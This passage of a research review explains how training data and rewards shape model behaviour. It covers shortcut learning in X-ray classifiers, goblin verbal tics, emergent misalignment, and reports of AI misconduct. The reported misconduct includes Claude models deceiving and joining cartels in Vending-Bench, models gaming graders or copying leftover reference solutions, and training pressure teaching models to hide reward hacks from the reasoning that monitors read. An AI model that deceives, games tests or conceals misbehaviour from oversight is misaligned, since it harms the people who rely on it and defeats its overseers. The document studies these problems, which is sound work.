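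Ranking X-rays by hospital alone, without examining the lungs, is enough to achieve much of the higher figure. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test set and got 0.861.

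The classifier also did much worse within each hospital than on the two together. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as for classifiers trained on only one hospital's X-rays (0.802 and 0.750). Training on both hardly improved its ability to tell which of two patients at the same hospital had pneumonia. Most of the jump to 0.931 on the combined X-rays must therefore come from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

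Joining the datasets created this pattern. The hospital is always the same within NIH's data, so it can't predict pneumonia there. It became a useful clue only when the researchers added data from a second hospital with a much higher rate of pneumonia.

To check that a model can tell which hospital an X-ray came from, Zech and colleagues trained another classifier to do this. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the tokens would have left plenty of other clues, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the picture's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

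The evidence so far is correlational. Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they changed the training data. They drew five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table, the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone is calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate, and the other two AUCs are measured.

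| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates at the training hospitals differed, the better the classifier did there, whichever hospital had more cases. This is strong evidence that it exploited the difference in rates. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the balanced dataset's 0.732 is 0.645 to 0.819, which overlaps the interval for 0.641, 0.552 to 0.730.

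Joining datasets doesn't necessarily make a classifier worse elsewhere. The classifier trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for those each trained on one hospital's data, although these intervals overlap too. But a developer could mistake 0.931 for a forecast of how well the classifier will do at a new hospital.

### Patients, scanners and labels

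Joining the datasets could create the pattern only because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's data. Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for this difference. First, most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Second, Mount Sinai's program labelled an X-ray positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Identical X-rays with identical reports from different hospitals could therefore get different labels, and a classifier would have to recognise the hospital to match both labels.

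Zech and colleagues couldn't determine how much each reason contributed. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, all labelled by the same program, pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. That 8-point difference between patient groups is small beside the 33-point gap between Mount Sinai and NIH, so labelling may well explain a good part of the gap. But this is only a hint, because emergency patients are presumably much sicker than most outpatients. A better check would be to apply one labelling rule to a sample of reports from each hospital. Any remaining gap would be due to the patients or to how radiologists write.

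A developer who trains and uses a classifier at a single hospital can have the same problem on a smaller scale. A classifier trained to tell whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department was right for all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

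Some patterns are the same at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as collapsed lung also show a tube. A classifier that looks for the tube would do well on such data but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing it at another hospital might not expose the problem, because doctors there use chest tubes too. To find it, someone has to check whether staff took the X-rays before or after treatment.

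Text collection can introduce patterns that are harder to recognise. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting loopholes in a task. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them increased or decreased it, depending on the documents. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. If the effect also occurs in ordinary pretraining, what people write about AI systems may shape how those systems behave, and an investigator who searches only for examples of the behaviour would miss this source.

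### Goblins in ChatGPT

Rewards can strengthen a habit that nobody set out to teach. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and traces the habit from users' complaints back to a reward. The account is unusually detailed for one about a commercial model.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was the cause, but a change in what users were asking about could also have contributed.

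The first useful correlation came with GPT-5.4, when the creatures became more common still. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses had the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response is

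(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but a ratio of 78 isn't enough to show that training was the cause. The system prompt alone may have led the model to mention goblins, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Sending the same ordinary requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would have controlled for this difference in topics.

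OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

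This is still a correlation, but a better-controlled one, because both groups of outputs answered the same tasks. The main doubt is whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves, since an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The researchers could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again. Since they had picked this reward from several, it would also have been sensible to confirm the preference on new outputs.

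The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the preference. Even a small preference can matter, because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that each training step multiplies the odds of a goblin metaphor by 1.01. After 500 steps, the odds would be about 145 times as high.

### From one personality to every answer

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without it during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. This correlation supports the idea that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. But mentions would have risen in much the same way if something else in the training run had encouraged creatures everywhere.

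Proportional growth can't explain the 78-fold difference, because it leaves the ratio unchanged. If goblin mentions rise from 8 to 24 per thousand Nerdy answers, and from 0.1 to 0.3 per thousand others, both triple and the ratio stays at 80. So the reward may explain why goblins became more common, but the training that OpenAI tracked doesn't explain why they were so concentrated in Nerdy answers. The system prompt or some earlier training is a more likely cause of that concentration.

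In the last step, developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI searched the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The proposed explanation is a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of these mention goblins, developers reuse the model's answers as examples, and the next model learns to mention goblins more readily.

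How strongly the words' presence in the training data supports the loop depends on how often they would occur in similar text that no earlier model had written. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy answers excluded. This fits the loop, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

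### What retraining would have added

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This intervention confirms that the Nerdy setting produced many of the mentions. If answers to Nerdy users had mentioned goblins only as often as answers to other users, total mentions of "goblin" would have dropped by about 66%. But retiring the personality changed how people used a finished model, so it isn't evidence of what the reward did during training. The same is true of the instruction against goblins that OpenAI added to Codex's prompt when employees noticed the habit in GPT-5.5.

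OpenAI also changed the training itself by removing the reward and filtering examples with creature words out of the training data. It reports no results from a model trained after these changes. Even if its next model had been free of goblins, it would have been unclear which change was responsible, because OpenAI made both at once.

OpenAI could separate the effects of the reward and the creature examples by retraining from a checkpoint saved before the personality training, with the reward, the examples, both, or neither. If goblins appeared in the version with only the examples, that would show that reusing them can sustain the habit without the reward. Goblins could also appear in the version with only the reward, and if they did so in answers without the Nerdy prompt, the reward's effect can spread beyond its intended setting. For the versions without the original reward, it would be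 better to substitute one that scores playfulness but ignores creatures, because dropping the reward entirely would also remove the rest of the personality training.

Even without such a test, OpenAI's explanation of the rise is fairly convincing, because the reward favoured the words and mentions grew while it was in use. It is much less clear how much the reuse of outputs added to the rise.

### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

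The goblins were a useless by-product. A reward can also teach bad behaviour because that behaviour helps the model score well, which makes the behaviour harder to remove without losing something useful.

The business-skills training of Claude Opus 4.7, which Ye and colleagues cite as a dataset with surprising side effects, may be a case of this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, the training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and it "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left it out of Opus 4.8. There may have been other causes, and Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of the business-skills training from that of the robustness training. It also doesn't describe the experiments behind its conclusion, so outsiders can't judge whether it rests on a retraining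 test or on weaker evidence.

The dishonesty had appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. A model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, manages stock and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. Anthropic gives these balances for Vending-Bench 2, at two settings for how much effort the model puts in:

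| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, but showed none of the other deceptive conduct seen before. Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. If so, leaving out the training reduced some of the model's legitimate skills along with its dishonesty. The balances can't show how much of the drop in earnings came from weaker skills and how much from less deception. Tasks in which lying brings no advantage, such as recognising a fraudulent supplier, would help separate the two.

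Comparing two releases is also not the same as a retraining test, because Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Andon Labs had also seen deception from Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Unless those models had similar training, the deception must have other origins too.

Tests of later models support the same conclusion. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5, tested in June, "a step back toward the earlier models". In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Reinforcement learning scores a model on tasks called training environments, and Anthropic has since said it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove those that encourage misaligned behaviour.

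### Looking for origins in training transcripts

In reinforcement learning, a model picks up habits from its own attempts at tasks and the scores those attempts receive. To look for problems in Opus 4.8's attempts, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's training. Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning each was. Researchers then read the summaries and some of the transcripts.

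In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from what the task was meant to test. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. The review also found that in some attempts the model recovered the reference solution from leftover files, such as a project's version history. An environment that leaves solutions in its files is a plausible source of this habit, because it can reward a model for finding an answer it was supposed to work out.

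A transcript shows that a behaviour occurred in training, but researchers need the scores to tell whether training encouraged it. A search for concerning conduct would also probably miss mentions of goblins, since each one is harmless by itself. OpenAI's method, which compares scores for outputs with and without a feature on the same task, suits such habits better.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

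Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If the scoring process has access to the reasoning, training can change what the model writes there. A model that loses reward for mentioning a hack can learn to stop hacking, but it can also learn to hack without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of such training from a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

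Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. Comparing the two runs gives good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning suppressed the mentions. The goblin inquiry had no such comparison with and without the suspected origin. The evidence is still weaker than a planned experiment would provide, because Google analysed a small run that already existed, and the two runs may have differed in other ways. The comparison also covers only the mentions, so it doesn't show that this pressure caused the increase in hacking.

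The pattern in that run originated in the information available to the scoring process, so an investigator could have read every task without finding the source. The increase in hacking was visible only in the model's solutions, and anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining.

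## Why training picked up this pattern and not another

An investigator can know how a pattern got into the training data and still not know why the model learned it. Many patterns usually fit the same examples, and the model learns only some of them. In Gao and colleagues' number puzzles, two rules fitted the examples equally well, yet Llama followed one almost twice as often as the other. Part of the explanation has to be the model's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it more likely to pick up one pattern than another when both fit the data.

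For a network trained from scratch, the bias comes from its design, its starting weights and the training procedure. For a fine-tuned language model, it also comes from what the model learned in pretraining.

### Predictive features and easy features

A feature's predictiveness is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, and its ease of extraction is how readily a network can compute it from the input. Predictiveness alone doesn't determine what a model learns. For example, BERT and RoBERTa both ignored one of the strong patterns in MNLI.

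An invented model with two weights shows how ease can decide between equally predictive features. Let the right answer *y* be 1 or −1. The first feature is 3*y* and the second is *y*, so both always reveal the answer, but the first is three times as large. The model's output is

w₁·(3*y*) + w₂·*y*.

If both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent raises w₁ three times as much as w₂. Training stops when the output equals *y*, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The first feature then supplies 0.9 of the output and the second 0.1. When the two disagree on a new input, the model's output follows the first feature.

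Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this kind of competition in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*. They made images that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, then trained image networks on versions in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. The networks mostly came to represent one of the two, usually the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily from the untrained network. In some of their synthetic datasets, an easy feature even suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

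In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied features' predictiveness and ease of extraction separately. Their artificial datasets had two features, one more predictive and the other easier to extract. They made a feature easier to extract by increasing its size, or harder by passing it through additional nonlinear steps. They then measured how much more a model relied on the easy feature than its predictiveness justified.

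Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer produced it. The linear result is consistent with the two-weight example, because the features in that example never disagreed during training. When features sometimes disagree, only one pair of weights minimises the squared error, and a linear model that trains for long enough will reach it whatever the features' sizes. Networks with hidden layers kept the bias even though the data showed which feature was more reliable.

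### Texture and shape

The best-known example in image recognition is a preference for texture over shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image network. When they trained the same network on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes texture useless as a clue, its figure rose to about 81%, so the network's design doesn't force it to use texture.

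*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that changing a network's design or training objective had small effects on this bias. Data augmentation, which alters training pictures to add variety, had a much larger effect. The usual method trains on a random crop of each picture, which can cut off an object's outline but leaves its texture visible. With gentler cropping and added blur, noise and colour distortion, networks classified pictures by shape rather than texture most of the time. Comparing only the original photographs with their labels would not have revealed this cause, because the cropping happens during training.

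In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a model that chose the shape 87% of the time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned the original test in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, because it forces a choice between two conflicting clues. When they instead suppressed one kind of clue at a time, they found that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as small contours. "Texture bias" is therefore a fair description of how these networks resolve a conflict between clues, but not of everything they use.

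### Insecure code and its controls

Emergent misalignment is the most closely studied case of unexpected generalisation in language models. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% better indicates how widely the behaviour spread, because nobody had chosen those questions because they elicited it.

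Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code alone was not enough. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a security course. The answers in the two insecure-code datasets were nearly identical, so the difference must come from what the requests implied about those answers.

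The lasting effects of training on the teaching version are less clear. Developers now use a related technique called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour and the developer removes that request afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, but also finds that prompts resembling the training request, or even negating it, can bring the behaviour back. A model trained on code for teaching might likewise behave badly in response to requests about teaching, which the standard questions wouldn't reveal.

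The teaching control also failed in one smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B separately on each dataset and collected 400 answers from each resulting model. Misaligned answers made up 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. Rates this low make a difference hard to detect, but these results don't support the original ordering.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main effect in GPT-4o, both with code and with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

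### Is it just the loss of safety training?

Any fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned earlier, so the harmful answers might be what remains when safety training wears off. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to this weakening. On this account, fine-tuning should have little of this effect on a model that never had safety training.

Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on wrong advice causes misalignment mainly by eroding safety training. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it had a misalignment score of 7% because of problems in a few narrow areas, but it was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning, so erosion of safety training can't be the main cause in GPT-4o.

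Fine-tuning on human-written answers may cause some misalignment even when the answers are good. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but the most upvoted answers caused some too. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment, along with some incoherence, after a few steps of training on harmless human-written data. Researchers therefore need a control with good answers to measure how much of the effect comes from the bad content.

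### Old bird names

Harmless data can also cause broad generalisation. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began answering questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Ye and colleagues list this dataset among those known to have surprising side effects. Kutsyk and Zieliński reproduced a similar case in Qwen3-14B by training it to associate numbers with city names such as "Danzig". The training data contained no nationalist text, but the model produced German nationalist content and history from the imperial and Nazi periods without being asked.

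Both the narrow rule "use old names for birds" and the broader rule "write like a 19th-century author" fit the training data. Pretraining can lead the model to connect them, because old bird names are much more common in old texts. Suppose the odds that a text comes from the 19th century are 1 to 10,000 before anyone reads it, and that each old bird name is 50 times as common in such texts. If the names are independent evidence, three of them multiply the odds by 50³, or 125,000, to 12.5 to 1 in favour of a 19th-century author.

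If a model already has an internal representation of when a text was written, fine-tuning could strengthen it, which would make all the old names more likely at once without carrying out this calculation explicitly. The same reasoning could apply to insecure code, which is more likely to come from a careless or malicious programmer unless someone requested it for a class.

### A character learned in pretraining

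Wang and colleagues develop this idea into the persona account. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because a stronger one makes the bad advice more likely, and this strengthens the character's other habits too. If the account is right, the relevant features should already exist before fine-tuning, and changing them directly should change the misbehaviour.

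To look for these features, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took 1,000 whose activity had increased strongly, and steered the model with each one.

The most effective feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Several other leading features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers chose these features because they steered the models well, so their success at steering is weaker evidence than it would be for a single feature chosen beforehand. The kinds of ordinary text that the features respond to are separate evidence, and they fit the account well.

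Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Some of the resulting models mentioned another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward indicates only how good an answer was, so it carries much less information than a full example of bad advice. Broad misalignment appeared anyway, which suggests that the model already had something for training to strengthen.

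OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features associated with the model's usual assistant character. Restoring the feature that had weakened most brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, without making their answers incoherent. Suppressing such features in the original model often had only a limited effect, so losing the assistant character doesn't seem to be enough to produce a malicious one.

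Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

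The removal result is weaker than it looks because the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so it had no narrow behaviour to generalise. A better test would prevent the broad behaviour while preserving the narrow one. Paulo and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Casademunt and colleagues, who removed selected concepts during training. Their models still learned the narrow task but became less misaligned, which is better evidence that the two behaviours depend on partly separate features.

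### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

The persona account describes what fine-tuning strengthens, but it doesn't explain why the model changes so broadly when it could learn only to give bad medical advice. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that training favours the broad solution because it is more efficient and more stable. Roughly, it fits the bad examples better for a given amount of change to the model, and small disturbances damage it less.

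A variant of the two-weight model shows what "more efficient" can mean. Let *g* be a weight that increases the harmfulness of every answer, and *t* a weight that does so only for medical answers and half as strongly. A medical answer then has harmfulness *g* + 0.5*t*, and any other answer has harmfulness *g*. All the training examples are medical, with a target harmfulness of 1.

| Solution | *g* | *t* | Harmfulness, medical | Harmfulness, other | Size of the change, √(*g*² + *t*²) |
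|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the narrow one requires a change more than twice as large. Gradient descent finds the broad one because *g* affects medical answers more strongly than *t* does. Training again picks up the easier feature, which here is a general tendency rather than part of an image.

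The account predicts that a model can learn the narrow solution if training penalises the broad one. Researchers do this by adding a second term to the loss:

loss on the bad advice + λ × KL(new model, original model).

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The researchers calculate it on prompts about other subjects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the table's example, the penalty would push *g* towards zero, so the model would rely on *t*. Paulo and colleagues report that Soligo's team used such a penalty to produce narrow misalignment without the general kind. This shows that the narrow solution exists, although ordinary training does not produce it.

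However, the narrow behaviour can rarely be separated completely from the broad one. Paulo and colleagues also cite a comparison by Kaczér and colleagues in which no method fully preserved the narrow behaviour and prevented the broad one. Riché and colleagues point out that the KL penalty discourages every change outside the training subject, including useful ones. One of their tests used bad sports advice in French to try to teach the model to answer in French everywhere without making it misaligned. Across nine such tests, the KL penalty performed worst overall among the existing methods they compared, although the results varied a lot. Its success in keeping misalignment narrow is therefore weak evidence about misalignment in particular, and many kinds of behaviour may be easier to learn broadly than narrowly.

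Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty by varying how the learning rate rose and fell as they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They looked for runs that fitted the advice at least as well as others but produced models that gave better answers elsewhere. The differences they found shrank as they tested on more questions, as chance differences would. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary training reliably leads to the broad solution, but they tried only a few kinds of learning-rate schedule on one dataset.

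Efficiency also needs explaining. In the example, training picks the broad solution because *g* was given a stronger effect than *t*, but a real model must have acquired such an imbalance somehow. One possible reason is that it learned a malicious character in pretraining. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) instead proposes a geometric explanation for why small edits to large models often change unrelated behaviour.

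### Tasks matter more than topics

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that how much a fine-tuned model misbehaves depends on what the user asks it to do. If fine-tuning simply turned on a malicious character, we might expect about the same amount of misbehaviour in all kinds of requests. The researchers combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on harmful answers and tested it on all the others.

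Misalignment spread readily between topics but less so between tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for instance, was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when critiquing a medical text. Misalignment did transfer strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. Some prompts also leave less room for a harmful answer. A summary of a mathematics passage, for example, can be wrong but is hard to make dangerous.

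To control for such differences, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which each task had two valid answers, A and B. In one task, A was the last item of a sequence and B was the first. They trained a small model from scratch on text containing both, taught it to prefer A everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give B for one task on one topic. The change again spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. Neither answer is more harmful, so a change can spread this way without the model having a malicious character.

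The change also spread further to other topics when the model had performed the task more accurately before the last round of fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a task well uses the same internal computation for every topic, so changing that computation for one topic changes it for the others. The comparison covers only six tasks, and part of the relationship arose because harder tasks were also harder to change in the original topic.

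These results explain where misalignment spreads better than they explain what form it takes. They don't show why training on insecure code should lead a model to praise dictators. Reversing the misalignment also didn't follow the pattern of its spread, since fine-tuning on good answers for almost any topic and task removed most of it everywhere.

A model's rapid recovery from misalignment may reflect surface features of the training data rather than a switch back to its usual character. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore GPT-4o. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similarly rapid recovery largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths were similar, the models became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Researchers should therefore match such features before drawing conclusions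 from how quickly a behaviour appears or disappears.

### Ordinary learning from similar examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data. If they are right, a fine-tuned model should behave worst on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training prompts.

They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, with 822 real user prompts that allow a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured the distance

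*d* = 1 − cos(*h*, μ),

where *h* is the original model's activations on the prompt and μ is the average of its activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so nearby prompts got more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each model. Zhang and colleagues give a more cautious estimate: they predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20–50% of the variation. Open-endedness is also a possible confound, because in three of the four datasets the nearby prompts tended to be more open-ended,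 which leaves more room for harm. The nearby prompts for insecure code did not show this tendency, and the correlation with distance was still strong.

A direct test is to change the form of the data and keep the content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice. The same content caused much less misalignment as code than as advice, with an average difference of 52.5%. This supports their account, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. It may also help explain why insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

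Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of making a model misbehave through its prompt. The figures are averages over four models.

| Method | Rank correlation with distance | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| A system prompt telling the model to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 | 17.5 |

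They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the averages combine very different results across models. With the evil system prompt, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's figure is almost the same as after fine-tuning. The persona account also doesn't require fine-tuning to strengthen a character equally for every prompt. If the character appears more readily on prompts like those in the training data, both accounts predict the same correlation.

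Distance from the average training prompt is also an incomplete explanation. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how harmful the answers were, but distance barely predicted these changes. A direction in the original model's activations, fitted to the harmfulness scores, predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 in three models.

### One character or several?

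Much of the disagreement between these accounts is about emphasis. Characters learned in pretraining could make the broad solution easy, while similarity to the training data determines where it appears. The accounts differ more clearly on whether all the datasets strengthen the same thing.

Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from several fine-tuned versions of Olmo. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. If both datasets had strengthened a single evil character in the same way, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

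Nadaf's results seem to conflict with this, because the directions he found for code overlapped heavily with those for other subjects. But he obtained them by describing a reckless speaker to a model that had not been fine-tuned. A model can have one general representation of recklessness even if different harmful datasets strengthen it by different amounts. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activated different combinations of persona features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour. These findings fit an explanation based on several overlapping characters better than one based on a single character.

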